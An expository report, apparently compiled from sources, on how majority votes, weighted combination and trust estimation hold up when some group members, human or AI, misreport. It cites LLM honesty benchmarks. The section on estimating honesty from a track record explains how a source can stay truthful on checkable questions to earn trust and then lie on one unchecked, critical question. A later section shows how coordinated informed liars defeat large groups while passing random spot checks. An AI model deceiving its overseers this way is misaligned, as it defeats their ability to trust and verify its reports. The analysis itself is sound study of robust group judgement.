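# Group judgement when some members sometimes misreport

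## What does it mean for a group's judgement to survive partial deception?

Groups settle questions of fact by voting, by discussion, or by combining their members' reports according to some formula. Juries, scientific panels, boards of advisers and sets of AI systems that answer the same question all work in these ways. All these methods depend on what the members say, which may differ from what they believe. The mathematical study of group accuracy goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. The theorem assumes that people vote as they believe.

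Suppose that a minister asks eleven advisers whether a dam will hold through the winter. Each adviser, thinking alone, is right about such questions 70% of the time. Seven of them say what they think. The other four lie on about half the questions, each deciding when to lie without consulting anyone, and the minister cannot tell their lies from candid answers. The minister follows the majority, which would be right about 92% of the time if all eleven were candid. With the four part-time liars, it is right about 82% of the time. The group's judgement has therefore survived in the sense that the majority is still more reliable than any single adviser, though it is less reliable than it would be if everyone were candid.

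### Notation

A few quantities describe this case and most others like it. An "agent" here is any member of the group, human or machine.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the eleven advisers |
|---|---|---|
| p, signal accuracy | Probability that an agent's private belief on a two-answer question is correct | 0.7 |
| f, share of liars | Fraction of the group that consists of part-time liars | 4/11, about 0.36 |
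| λ, lying rate | Fraction of questions on which a part-time liar misreports | 0.5 |
| r, report accuracy | Probability that what an agent says is correct, counting both error and misreporting | 0.7 for the candid seven, 0.5 for the liars |
| ρ, error correlation | How far two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance gives | 0 |

The value of r for a liar follows from p and λ. A question with two answers leaves a liar only one way to misreport, which is to reverse its own belief. Its report can then be correct for either of two reasons. The liar may hold the right belief and state it, with probability p(1 − λ), or it may hold the wrong belief and reverse it, with probability (1 − p)λ. Adding the two gives

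r = p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ.

For the four lying advisers this comes to 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, so their reports are no more accurate than a coin toss. Rearranging the formula gives r = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2λ). An agent's advantage over a coin toss is p − ½, and lying multiplies that advantage by 1 − 2λ. An adviser with p = 0.7 who lies on a tenth of questions has a report accuracy of 0.66. One who lies on half has a report accuracy of 0.5, regardless of expertise. If an adviser lies on more than half of questions, the reports are wrong more often than right.

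An informed liar knows the correct answer (p = 1). Every lie it tells is false and every candid report is true, so r = 1 − λ.

The formula assumes that whether an agent lies is unrelated to whether its belief is correct. That may well be untrue, since an agent with something to hide may lie mostly when it is sure of the facts. If an adviser with p = 0.7 and λ = 0.5 lies only when its belief is correct, it gives candid, correct reports on just 20% of questions, and r drops to 0.2. If it instead lies on every question where its belief is wrong, and the remaining lies fall on questions where its belief is correct, r rises to 0.8. Estimating the damage therefore requires knowing which questions the adviser lies about, as well as how often it lies.

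### Mistakes, misreports, lies and selective truths

A misreport is a report that differs from what the agent believes, whether or not the report is true. An adviser who sincerely but wrongly says that a dam will hold has made an honest mistake, not a misreport. Lying is usually defined more narrowly in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A misreport requires only the first two. A juror who thinks the defendant guilty but votes "innocent" for tactical reasons has misreported, even if the juror doesn't want to change anyone's mind about the facts. The motive doesn't affect the vote count, and "part-time liar" covers any agent that misreports on some questions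 and reports truthfully on the rest.

A lie can also be true by accident. In the encyclopedia's example, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there. Ibbieta's statement falls under the term (1 − p)λ in the formula above, which is the share of reports that are true because the member was both mistaken and lying.

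Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that produce text, have had to make the same distinctions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in such models, compares a model's statement with its belief to measure honesty, and its belief with the facts to measure accuracy. In this report's notation, dishonesty contributes to λ and inaccuracy lowers p. Separating the two requires some access to the model's beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that researchers often lack insight into what a model believes, if it believes anything, and that honesty then has no operational definition. An observer who has an answer key but no access to beliefs can still measure r, but cannot separate the false reports into errors and lies.

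*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) avoids part of the difficulty by focusing on questions the model can answer correctly. It measures lying as the probability of an untrue answer when the model is given a reason to lie. On such questions p is close to 1, so the rate of false reports and the lying rate are nearly equal. On harder questions the same measure would count some honest mistakes as lies and miss lies like Ibbieta's.

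λ does not cover reports that are true but selective. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies truthfully that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and some count it as a lie, though the traditional definition does not. Members cannot palter in a yes-or-no vote, because there is nothing to select, but they have many chances to in a discussion. An adviser who mentions the one inspection that the dam passed, but not the two that it failed, has λ = 0 and may still mislead the whole group.

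### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group that decides by simple majority between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right, that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that they vote sincerely. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, also stipulate that neither answer is more likely than the other at the outset. For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

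P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The theorem says that P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, the majority gets worse with size and P(n) approaches 0.

Adding two voters to an existing group shows why. They can change the verdict only if the group was split by one vote and both newcomers vote against its majority. Apart from one voter on the winning side, the votes in such a split cancel out, so the verdict was right with probability p. The newcomers overturn a right verdict with probability p(1 − p)² and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)p². For p = 0.7, these are 0.063 and 0.147. Whenever p exceeds one half, the newcomers are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one.

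The formula gives 0.92 for eleven voters with p = 0.7, which is the case of the minister's advisers when all are candid. Grofman and colleagues note that thirteen voters are enough to pass 0.99 when p = 0.8. Adding voters raises the majority's reliability far more slowly when p is close to one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group sizes at which the majority becomes more than 80% reliable: 17 voters for an individual accuracy of 0.6, 71 for 0.55, 1,771 for 0.51 and 7,083 for 0.505. Occasional lying moves the accuracy of reports towards one half, where adding voters helps least.

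Misreporting by definition breaks the theorem's assumption that voters are sincere. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) lists this assumption as one of the theorem's two main limitations, the other being that it fails when beliefs lean towards the wrong answer, and looks for a voting scheme that would give voters a reason to be truthful. But the theorem can still hold when some votes are insincere, because it depends on whether votes are correct, whatever the voters believe. If everyone lies independently at the same modest rate, the theorem holds with p replaced by r, the probability that a vote is correct, provided that r is still above one half.

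Misreporting can also break the other assumptions. Competence fails for any agent whose r falls below one half, and equal accuracy fails as soon as some members lie and others do not. The advisers' 82% therefore comes from adding up the probabilities of all the ways in which seven votes of accuracy 0.7 and four coin tosses can produce at least six correct answers. Unequal accuracy matters little in large groups, because the majority still approaches certainty as long as average accuracy is above one half, as Grofman and colleagues show. Small groups can behave oddly, as in their example of three voters with accuracies 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The third voter could be someone informed who always lies. When exactly two of the three agree, they are right two times in three, but when all three agree, they are always wrong.

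Coordinated lying breaks the independence assumption, whether the liars have agreed among themselves or the same thing triggers each of them. Suppose the four advisers still lie on half of all questions but now choose the same half. Each one's report accuracy remains 0.5, but any two of them are now both wrong on 29% of questions, compared with 25% if they lied independently, and ρ rises from 0 to 0.16. A liar outside the group can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of trials in which lying witnesses seem honest. Even jurors who never speak to one another will make the same mistake in such cases, because they have all heard the same testimony.

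That entry also describes a revised theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which allows for circumstances that mislead most voters at once. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones under this theorem, but their reliability levels off at the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. For example, a trigger for lying might be present on a tenth of questions and push average report accuracy below one half on those questions. If the average is above one half on all the others, a very large group will be right about 90% of the time, and adding more members of the same kind will not improve on that.

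### Voting, discussion and weighted combination

A majority vote gives every report the same weight. A misreport in such a vote can do no more harm than one wrong vote, because it doesn't change what the other members believe.

When members discuss a question before voting, a false report can change what honest members believe and therefore how they vote. Discussion also spreads good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually raises individual accuracy, because each member draws on more sources, but grants that groups sometimes share misleading evidence and follow bad leaders. A member who lies only some of the time can contribute both good and misleading evidence to the same discussion.

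Weighted combination counts some reports for more than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that when members judge independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each member a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). A member who is right 90% of the time then counts for a little over five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Where members misreport, r has to replace p. A liar with r = 0.5 gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, and one with r below one half gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from that liar counts as evidence for "no". For the minister's eleven advisers, this means ignoring the four liars and taking a majority of the other seven, which is right about 87% of the time. That recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost to the lying. To use this rule,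 the minister has to know who the liars are, or at least have a fair estimate of each adviser's r.

### Standards of survival

The most obvious standard is that the group's verdict should be correct. The probability that it is correct is the group reliability. For the advisers this is 82%, so by this standard their judgement is impaired but still usable.

A stricter standard requires the group to be right more often than its best member, since otherwise the minister could save time by consulting that person alone. Shapley and Grofman give an example in which nobody lies and the group is usually right but still fails this test. Five members have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, while either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time. The weighted vote, which follows the two strongest members when they agree and the majority of the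 other three when they do not, is right 92.7% of the time. A group can also pass this test and be nearly useless. If three independent voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right 51.5% of the time.

Lying complicates the idea of a best member. The best-informed member may lie, and no method of counting reports could match that member's private accuracy. It is fairer to compare the group's judgement with the member whose reports are most accurate, because everyone else has only the reports to go on.

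Another possible requirement is that the members themselves end up with accurate beliefs. This matters when they will later act separately, as citizens and scientists do. Members can hold accurate beliefs while the group reaches a wrong verdict, and the reverse can also happen. The *Jury Theorems* entry describes a jury of nine in which every member believes that the defendant is guilty. One juror reasons that a single vote matters only if the other eight split evenly, that an even split would mean four competent people believe in innocence, and that "innocent" is therefore the safer vote. If all nine reason this way, they acquit unanimously. If the defendant is guilty, the verdict is wrong even though every juror's belief is accurate and everyone who misreported wanted the right result. According to the entry, this probably doesn't happen often in real juries, because the argument works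 only for a juror who assumes that the others are voting sincerely, and many voters care about sincerity for its own sake.

Conversely, better-informed members produced a worse verdict in simulations reported in *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well* (Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes, 2018). Agents gathered evidence about a single claim and shared their opinion with their neighbours in a network once they were fairly sure of it. Each agent had a double that received the same evidence but did not communicate. The communicating agents were individually more accurate than their doubles, but their majority vote was less accurate than the doubles' vote. When each piece of evidence was right only 55% of the time, the gap was almost 20 percentage points even in the largest groups, of 100 agents. No agent lied, but communication made the agents' errors more alike, so fewer of them cancelled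 out in the vote. Voting helped more when evidence arrived more often than messages.

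## How much can be learned from one agent that lies only sometimes?

Before weighing the reports of eleven advisers, the minister needs to know how informative one adviser's report is. The simplest case is an adviser who knows the answer to every yes-or-no question (p = 1) and lies on a fraction λ of them, chosen at random. The minister can be right every time by believing every report if λ = 0, or the opposite of every report if λ = 1. A constant liar is therefore as informative as an honest adviser, once the minister knows about the lying. An adviser who lies half the time, like the four in the minister's group, provides no information about the answers.

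Sometimes a listener can learn the truth without knowing whether the speaker is lying. In *Games With Oracles That Lie*, Regan (2015) gives a classic puzzle in which a traveller at a fork in the road meets a man who either always tells the truth or always lies. One road leads to Wonderland and the other to death, and the traveller may ask one question. One solution is to ask the man whether he would say "yes" if asked whether the left road leads to Wonderland. A truthful man would answer the inner question correctly and says so. A liar would answer it falsely, but he also lies about what he would say, so the two lies cancel out. This works because the man's answers depend on the truth, whether he states it or reverses it. If he tosses a coin and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the question, no wording will help.

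### The information in each answer

Information theory measures the cases in between. Its unit, the bit, is the information in a truthful answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The channel capacity of a source is the most information that its answers can carry on average. For an informed adviser who lies at random with probability λ, it is

C = 1 − H(λ), where H(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ).

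H(λ) is the entropy of the lying, a measure of how unpredictable it is. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) reports a result by Alfréd Rényi that converts capacity into the number of questions needed. A questioner who picks questions at random needs about log₂ M / (1 − H(λ)) of them to find one item among M with a fixed probability of success, when M is large. The last column below gives this number for a million items.

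| Lying rate λ | Capacity, in bits per answer | Approximate questions needed to find one item in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |

The first few lies remove the most information. An adviser who openly declined to answer a tenth of the questions would supply 0.9 bits per question, but one who lies on a tenth supplies only 0.53, because the minister doesn't know which answers to disregard. When the adviser also makes honest mistakes, 1 − r replaces λ in the formula. A candid adviser with p = 0.7 supplies about 0.12 bits per answer, and lying on a tenth of questions cuts this to about 0.08.

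A constant liar's report is less informative than a truthful one when a question has more than two possible answers. With four equally likely answers, a truthful report gives two bits of information. A constant liar's report rules out only one answer, so it gives about 0.4 bits.

### Questioning a liar repeatedly

A minister could compensate for a low capacity by asking more questions. Repeating a question may not work, since an adviser who has once lied about a dam will probably tell the same lie again. It is better to ask different questions whose answers constrain one another, as a lawyer does in cross-examination.

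Mathematicians have studied this problem as the Rényi–Ulam game. A responder picks an item from a known set, and a questioner tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The responder may lie in some of the answers. According to Pelc, Rényi proposed the game in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam later came up with it independently. Ulam asked how many questions it would take to find a number between one and a million if the responder could lie once or twice.

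Without lies, twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one number out of a million. Pelc proved that 25 are needed if the responder may lie once, and Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, found a simple strategy that gives the same result for many sizes of set. A counting argument shows why fewer than 25 are not enough. With q questions, each number is compatible with q + 1 sequences of answers: one with no lie, and one for each place where the lie could fall. A million numbers therefore need 1,000,000 × (q + 1) different sequences, and only 2^q exist. For q = 24, 25 million sequences are needed but fewer than 17 million exist. For q = 25, 26 million are needed and more than 33 million exist. A questioner who instead asked each of the original twenty questions twice, and a third time if the answers differed, might need 41 questions.

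A part-time liar tells more lies as the questioning goes on, so a limit on the fraction of lies is more realistic than a limit on their number. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) asked how large that fraction can be if the questioner must identify the item with certainty and the responder chooses when to lie to do the most harm. They found that the largest fraction depends on the rules of the game.

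| Rules of questioning | Threshold for the fraction of lies |
|---|---|
| The responder sees all the questions before answering any | 1/4 |
| The questioner hears each answer before asking the next question, and the limit applies to the total | 1/3 |
| As above, but the limit applies at every point in the game | 1/2 |

Below each threshold, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Above it, the questioner cannot be sure of winning, except with very small sets. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, add that the questioner also loses when the fraction of lies is exactly one third or one half under the corresponding rules. At exactly one quarter, the questioner can still win, but needs a number of questions proportional to the number of items.

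The threshold of one quarter comes from showing the responder the questions in advance. Any yes-or-no question separates at most about half of all the possible pairs of items, so some pair must have the same correct answers to about half of the questions. The responder can find that pair and answer half of the remaining questions as if the first item were correct and half as if the second were. Each item then fits the answers if about a quarter of them are lies, so the questioner cannot tell which is correct.

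A questioner who hears each answer before asking the next question would notice that those two items were left and concentrate on them, so the responder needs to keep three items possible. Suppose that there are 90 questions and the limit is 30 lies. For any question, at least two of the items A, B and C have the same true answer, and the responder gives that answer. Each answer is therefore a lie with respect to at most one item. If 30 answers are lies with respect to A, at most 60 are lies with respect to B or C, and the responder can balance these so that both items remain possible.

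A limit that applies at every point prevents the responder from lying repeatedly at first and making up for it with honest answers later. If the first 30 answers all contradict A, then A could be correct only if all 30 were lies, which the limit forbids.

How much a questioner can learn also depends on the kind of question allowed. Dhagat and colleagues consider a questioner who may ask only about single binary digits of a number. With 100 questions submitted in advance and at most ten lies, the questioner can be sure of identifying the number only if there are no more than 16 possibilities. The responder could use all ten lies on one digit, so the questioner has to ask about every digit 21 times. If the questioner hears each answer before asking the next question, the maximum rises to 256 possibilities. A questioner who can combine several digits in one question does much better, because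 a lie about one digit then conflicts with answers about others.

These thresholds assume a responder who lies strategically and a questioner who insists on certainty. If the lies are random and a high probability of success is enough, the questioner can succeed at any λ other than one half. A minister whose adviser lies at random on 40% of questions can still identify one item among a million after roughly 700 questions. A strategic liar who may lie on 40% of questions, counted over the whole game, can prevent the minister from ever being certain. But Pelc reports that for any fraction below one half, the questioner can still narrow the possibilities to a small set whose size does not grow with the number of items.

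### Estimating honesty from a track record

The minister usually doesn't know λ and has to estimate it from answers that can be checked. A standard method, the Beta–Bernoulli model, treats every statement as having the same unknown probability of being true. For an informed adviser this probability is 1 − λ. If all values from 0 to 1 seem equally likely at the start, then after t true statements and s false ones the estimate is

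(t + 1) / (t + s + 2).

An adviser whose 20 checked statements were all true has an estimated honesty rate of 21/22, or about 0.95. Under the model, there is still an 11% chance that the true rate is below 0.9.

Now suppose the adviser lies only on the twenty-first question, whether the dam will hold, and the minister cannot check the answer in time. Evacuating the valley means a loss of 1 unit, and staying means a loss of 10 if the dam fails. Before hearing from the adviser, the minister thinks the two outcomes equally likely and would evacuate. After the adviser says the dam will hold, the minister puts the chance of failure at 1/22, expects a loss of about 0.45 from staying, and stays. The dam fails, so trusting the adviser has raised the loss from 1 to 10. The minister would have made the same decision after only nine checked truths.

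The estimate of 0.95 was accurate as an average, because the adviser told the truth on 20 of 21 questions. The mistake was to assume that the last question was like the others. A longer record would not have helped, because an adviser who is planning one important lie tells the truth whenever the minister can check. If the minister begins by giving a 5% chance to such a plan and a 95% chance to complete honesty, the chances are still 5% and 95% after 20 true statements. If the alternative to the plan is an adviser whose rate of honesty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that adviser would tell 20 truths in a row only one time in 21, so the chance of a planned lie rises from 5% to just over half.

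Unannounced checks make it harder for an adviser to lie only on unchecked questions, but they don't help if the adviser can see that nobody will know the answer until it is too late. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, use the same formula for trust in a computer simulation. They acknowledge that in their model, too, a liar could build trust with verifiable statements and then do serious damage with statements the listener could not check.

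### Lies that are only probably false

In the simulation, a magician tosses one of eleven coins 500 times, and a player tries to work out which coin it is. The coins land heads 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time. The magician knows which coin it is and tells the player a prediction before each toss. The player updates her beliefs about the coin after hearing the prediction and again after seeing the toss, then adjusts her trust in the magician based on whether the prediction came true.

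Her trust, τ, starts at 0.5 and determines how she interprets the predictions. For a coin that lands heads with probability b, she takes the probability of hearing "heads" to be τb + (1 − τ)(1 − b). If τ is close to 1, a prediction counts for almost as much as an observed toss. At τ = 0.5 it has no effect, and if τ is close to 0 it counts as evidence for the opposite outcome.

Trpin and colleagues use "partial lie" for a statement that the speaker thinks is probably, but not certainly, false. The term concerns the speaker's confidence, not how often the speaker lies. Predicting "tails" is an outright lie if the speaker knows the coin always lands heads, but a partial lie if the speaker knows it lands heads 80% of the time. The partial lie comes true on a fifth of tosses.

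Trpin and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and measured the damage mainly by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the player's probabilities and the truth. When the magician lied constantly, outright lies did little damage in the longer term because the player soon learned to reverse them. Predictions about a fair coin also did little damage because she learned to ignore them. Lies that the magician was between 60% and 90% sure were false did the most damage. They conclude that partial lies do more damage than outright lies over a long series of interactions.

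This result depends largely on the trust rule. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the magician always says "tails", the predictions come true on a fifth of tosses, so τ settles near 0.2. By the player's formula, the probability of hearing "tails" is then 0.68 for the right coin and 0.74 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Each prediction therefore shifts the odds about 9% towards the wrong coin, while each toss shifts them back by only about 4% on average. The player slowly becomes convinced of the wrong coin, as Trpin and colleagues also observed. Yet the predictions contained no useful information, because the magician would have said "tails" every time for any coin that favours heads, and a player who noticed the pattern could have ignored them without losing anything.

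In the simulation, an honest magician who always says "heads" about the same coin misleads the player almost as badly, so dishonesty cannot be the whole explanation. How the magician lies also makes a large difference. When he always named the less likely side, the player's probability for the correct coin failed to reach 0.95 in 44% of cases across all coins and lying rates. When he tossed the coin in secret and announced the opposite of what he saw, the figure was 7%. It was zero when he foresaw each toss and announced the opposite, and also when the player ignored him.

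Trpin and colleagues tested a more trusting player, who believed the magician for the first 10, 25 or 50 rounds and then ignored him until his record fell below a set level. Partial lies in the middle range were still the most harmful. But this player eventually went back to the original trust rule, so the test doesn't show how a listener with a different rule would fare. Trpin and colleagues also found that players who listened to the magician often identified the correct coin sooner than players who ignored him. However, their average times leave out runs in which the player never became confident of the correct coin, which makes listening look faster than it was.

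The simulation varied the lying rate separately, and here part-time lying was fairly harmless. If the magician lies on 60% of tosses of a coin that always lands the same way, trust settles near 0.4 and the player largely disregards him. This agrees with the capacity formula, which gives such a source only 0.03 bits per answer. But the player sees the result of every toss right after the prediction, so the magician can never use the trust he has earned to mislead the player on an unchecked question.

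### Judging a source by one's own beliefs

Listeners who cannot check a source's statements often judge the source by how plausible those statements seem. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model this as a problem with two unknowns, whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and the source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source says "yes" half the time. If the source says the claim is true, then by Bayes' rule the probability of the claim rises to 25% and the probability that the source is reliable falls to 17%.

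People seem to reason in a similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how participants revised their view of a source that had endorsed an unlikely hypothesis, and the results supported the model. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also examines how opinions of a source and of its message affect each other.

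Bovens and Hartmann's model cannot represent a source that is wrong more often than chance. A model by Erik Olsson can, because it allows any reliability from 0 to 1. The listener updates their belief in the claim using the average of the reliabilities they think the source might have, then updates their view of the source's reliability according to how well the report fits their earlier belief. Researchers also use this model to represent individual members in simulations of whole communities.

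Judging a source by its reports can go badly wrong when the listener starts with a mistaken belief. Suppose that a claim is true but the listener gives it a 10% chance. The listener also thinks each possible reliability of the source, from 0 to 1, is probable in proportion to its size, so initial trust averages two thirds. An honest, well-informed source says repeatedly that the claim is true. The listener's belief rises to 18% after the first report and 21% after the second. By then, average trust has fallen to 0.47, which is worse than a coin toss, so the listener begins to treat "yes" as evidence for "no". Belief drops to 19% after the third report and 14% after the fourth.

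Much of the problem comes from updating one step at a time. After the first report, the listener's opinions of the claim and the source are linked, because the source is probably reliable if the claim is true. Updating step by step discards that link. A listener who started with the same opinions but considered all the reports together would reach 25% after two reports, 31% after three and 50% after eight.

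Even with the correct calculation, a listener cannot distinguish a constant liar from an honest source if both keep repeating the same answer. If the listener starts with the same initial trust as before but gives the claim an even chance, ten identical lies would leave them 92% sure of a falsehood. Two listeners who differ in their initial trust can also hear the same report and move further apart. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that this can happen to listeners who follow Bayes' rule, even when their prior views about the claim do not affect how they process the evidence. If one listener thinks the source is right 80% of the time and another thinks it is right 30% of the time, a single "yes" takes them from an even chance to 80% and 30%. They could find out which of them has judged the source correctly by checking some of its other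 statements or by comparing its reports with those of several other sources.

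## How much lying can a majority vote absorb?

The simplest way for a minister to compare several advisers' reports on the same question is to follow the majority. This requires no estimate of anyone's honesty, but it counts a lie as much as a candid answer. Whether the majority is still right depends partly on how many of the reports are lies, but more on whether the liars lie on the same questions and whether they know the truth.

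### Independent lies

Suppose that a fraction f of a large population are part-time liars. They are as well informed as everyone else, and each of them reverses their own belief on a fraction λ of questions, chosen at random. A candid member's report is correct with probability p and a liar's with probability p − λ(2p − 1). The average report accuracy is therefore

(1 − f)p + f[p − λ(2p − 1)] = p − fλ(2p − 1).

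The product fλ is the share of all reports that are lies. The group's average advantage over a coin toss is (p − ½)(1 − 2fλ), so if p is above one half, the average report is better than a coin toss as long as fλ is below one half. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved that the majority in a large group is then very likely to be right, provided the reports are independent. This holds even if a minority of members lie on every question, or if every member lies less than half the time.

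In small groups, an average accuracy slightly above one half does not guarantee that the majority will be right more often than wrong. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three voters with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time. They also show that an average above about 0.53 is enough for independent voters in a group of any size.

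If p = 0.7, f = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, a fifth of all reports are lies, and average accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.62. If the minister draws eleven voters at random from this population, the probability that their majority is right falls from about 0.92 to 0.80. With 101 voters, the probability is still about 0.99 even with the lying.

More voters can make up for independent lies, but the number needed rises steeply as the share of lies, fλ, approaches one half. Grofman and colleagues give a formula for the trade-off between voters' accuracy and their number. By that formula, a group with p = 0.7 needs about three times as many voters when a fifth of reports are lies as when everyone is candid, about 30 times as many when two fifths are lies, and about 120 times as many when the share reaches 45%. A minister with only eleven advisers therefore can't rely on their majority just because fewer than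 half of their reports are lies.

### The same number of lies, told together

Now keep f = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, but let all the liars lie on the same half of the questions.

If they report the opposite of what they believe, they are sometimes right by accident. On the questions they choose, the average accuracy of reports is (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which here is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. This is above one half whenever f is below one half, so a large group is still right on every question. But 0.54 is only slightly above one half, so small groups do worse. A majority vote of eleven members is right on only 61% of the chosen questions, compared with 92% of the others.

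Informed liars, who know the correct answer, are never right by accident when they lie. On the chosen questions, only the candid members supply correct votes, and the average accuracy is (1 − f)p. This falls below one half when

f > 1 − 1/(2p),

which is about 0.29 for p = 0.7. Above that share, coordinated informed liars defeat a large group on every question they choose. On the remaining questions they vote correctly and the group is right, so its overall reliability tends to 1 − λ.

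The table compares these patterns for the same population. The last three columns give group reliability when p = 0.7, f = 0.4 and λ = 0.5.

| Pattern of lying | A large group is right on every question if | 11 voters | 101 voters | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, reversing own beliefs | fλ < ½ | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Independent, informed | f(λ − ½) < (1 − f)(p − ½) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
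| Coordinated, reversing own beliefs | f < ½ | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Coordinated, informed | f < 1 − 1/(2p) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In every row, a fifth of all reports are lies and the average report accuracy is 0.62. The independent liars lie at random half the time, so their reports are no more accurate than a coin toss, whatever they know. In the last row, adding voters makes the group less accurate because a small group sometimes contains few liars by luck, but a large one almost always contains close to 40%.

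The average lying rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Suppose the coordinated informed liars, who make up 40% of the group, lie on only 5% of questions. Just 2% of all reports are then lies, and average report accuracy is 0.80, higher than if ordinary candid members replaced the liars. A minister who checked a random sample of reports would conclude that the group was unusually good. Yet a large group is wrong on every question the liars choose to lie about, and those may be the questions that matter most. If the same liars lied independently, they would have to lie on more than 80% of questions to defeat a large group, and almost a third of all reports would then be lies.

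The threshold 1 − 1/(2p) also appears in research on opinion leaders. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) describes Philip Boland's 1989 extension of Condorcet's theorem to voters who may follow such a leader. Each voter copies the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes on their own belief. When the leader is wrong, the copied votes do the same damage as an equal share of coordinated informed lies. If the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), the majority in a large group is right whatever the leader says, but above that threshold the majority votes as the leader does.

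*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to groups with unequal members, some of whom may be malicious, and to questions with more than two answers. The "leader" can be any common influence, such as a lobbyist or bad weather that disturbs a set of sensors. With p = 0.7 and two answers, about 420 voters guarantee 95% reliability if a fifth of votes follow a leader who is always wrong. If 28% do, which is just short of the threshold, the number rises to about 94,000. These figures are cautious, and a little under half as many voters would actually be enough, but a group just inside the threshold must still be very large to be that reliable.

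A group does better when its liars are split into camps that lie independently of each other. Suppose the 40% of members who are informed liars form two equal camps, and each camp independently lies on half of the questions. A large group is then wrong only when both camps lie, because the candid members and one truthful camp together cast 62% correct votes. Its reliability is 75%, up from 50% when all the liars act as one camp. With four camps of 10% each, the group is wrong only when all four lie, and reliability is about 94%. As the camps become smaller and more numerous, the result approaches that of each liar acting independently.

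### Close questions

The calculations so far treat every question as equally hard. Suppose instead that p is 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.55 on the other half, so that it still averages 0.7. To defeat a large group, coordinated informed liars must make up 41% of it on the easy questions but only a little over 9% on the hard ones. Now suppose they make up 10% of the group and lie on half of the questions. If they lie on the easy half, they never defeat the group. If they choose questions without regard to difficulty, they defeat it on a quarter of all questions, and if they lie on the hard half, they defeat it on half of all questions.

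A liar who knows how the others will vote can choose still more precisely when to lie. For example, ten candid advisers with p = 0.7 might be joined by an eleventh who knows the correct answer and votes last. The eleventh vote matters only when the other ten split evenly, which happens on about 10% of questions. If the eleventh adviser always tells the truth, the majority is right 95% of the time. Lying on a random 10% of questions reduces this by only one percentage point, because nine in ten of the lies don't change the verdict. Lying only when the others are split takes the same number of lies but reduces the majority's accuracy to 85%, because every lie changes the verdict.

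Even random lies do more damage when a vote is close. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) considers voters who vote at random and a machine that records the opposite of each vote with a small probability ε. The machine flips each vote independently, so it has the same effect as independent lying. In a very large electorate, the recorded winner differs from the true one with probability arccos(1 − 2ε)/π. An error rate of 1% changes about 6% of results. If a fifth of votes are flipped, as in the population with f = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, almost 30% change.

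No other voting rule would protect a close vote much better. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved that, among rules that favour neither answer and give each voter only a little influence, majority voting is the least sensitive to votes being flipped independently in very large electorates. The result doesn't cover an adviser who waits for a tie before lying.

### Correlated votes and effective group size

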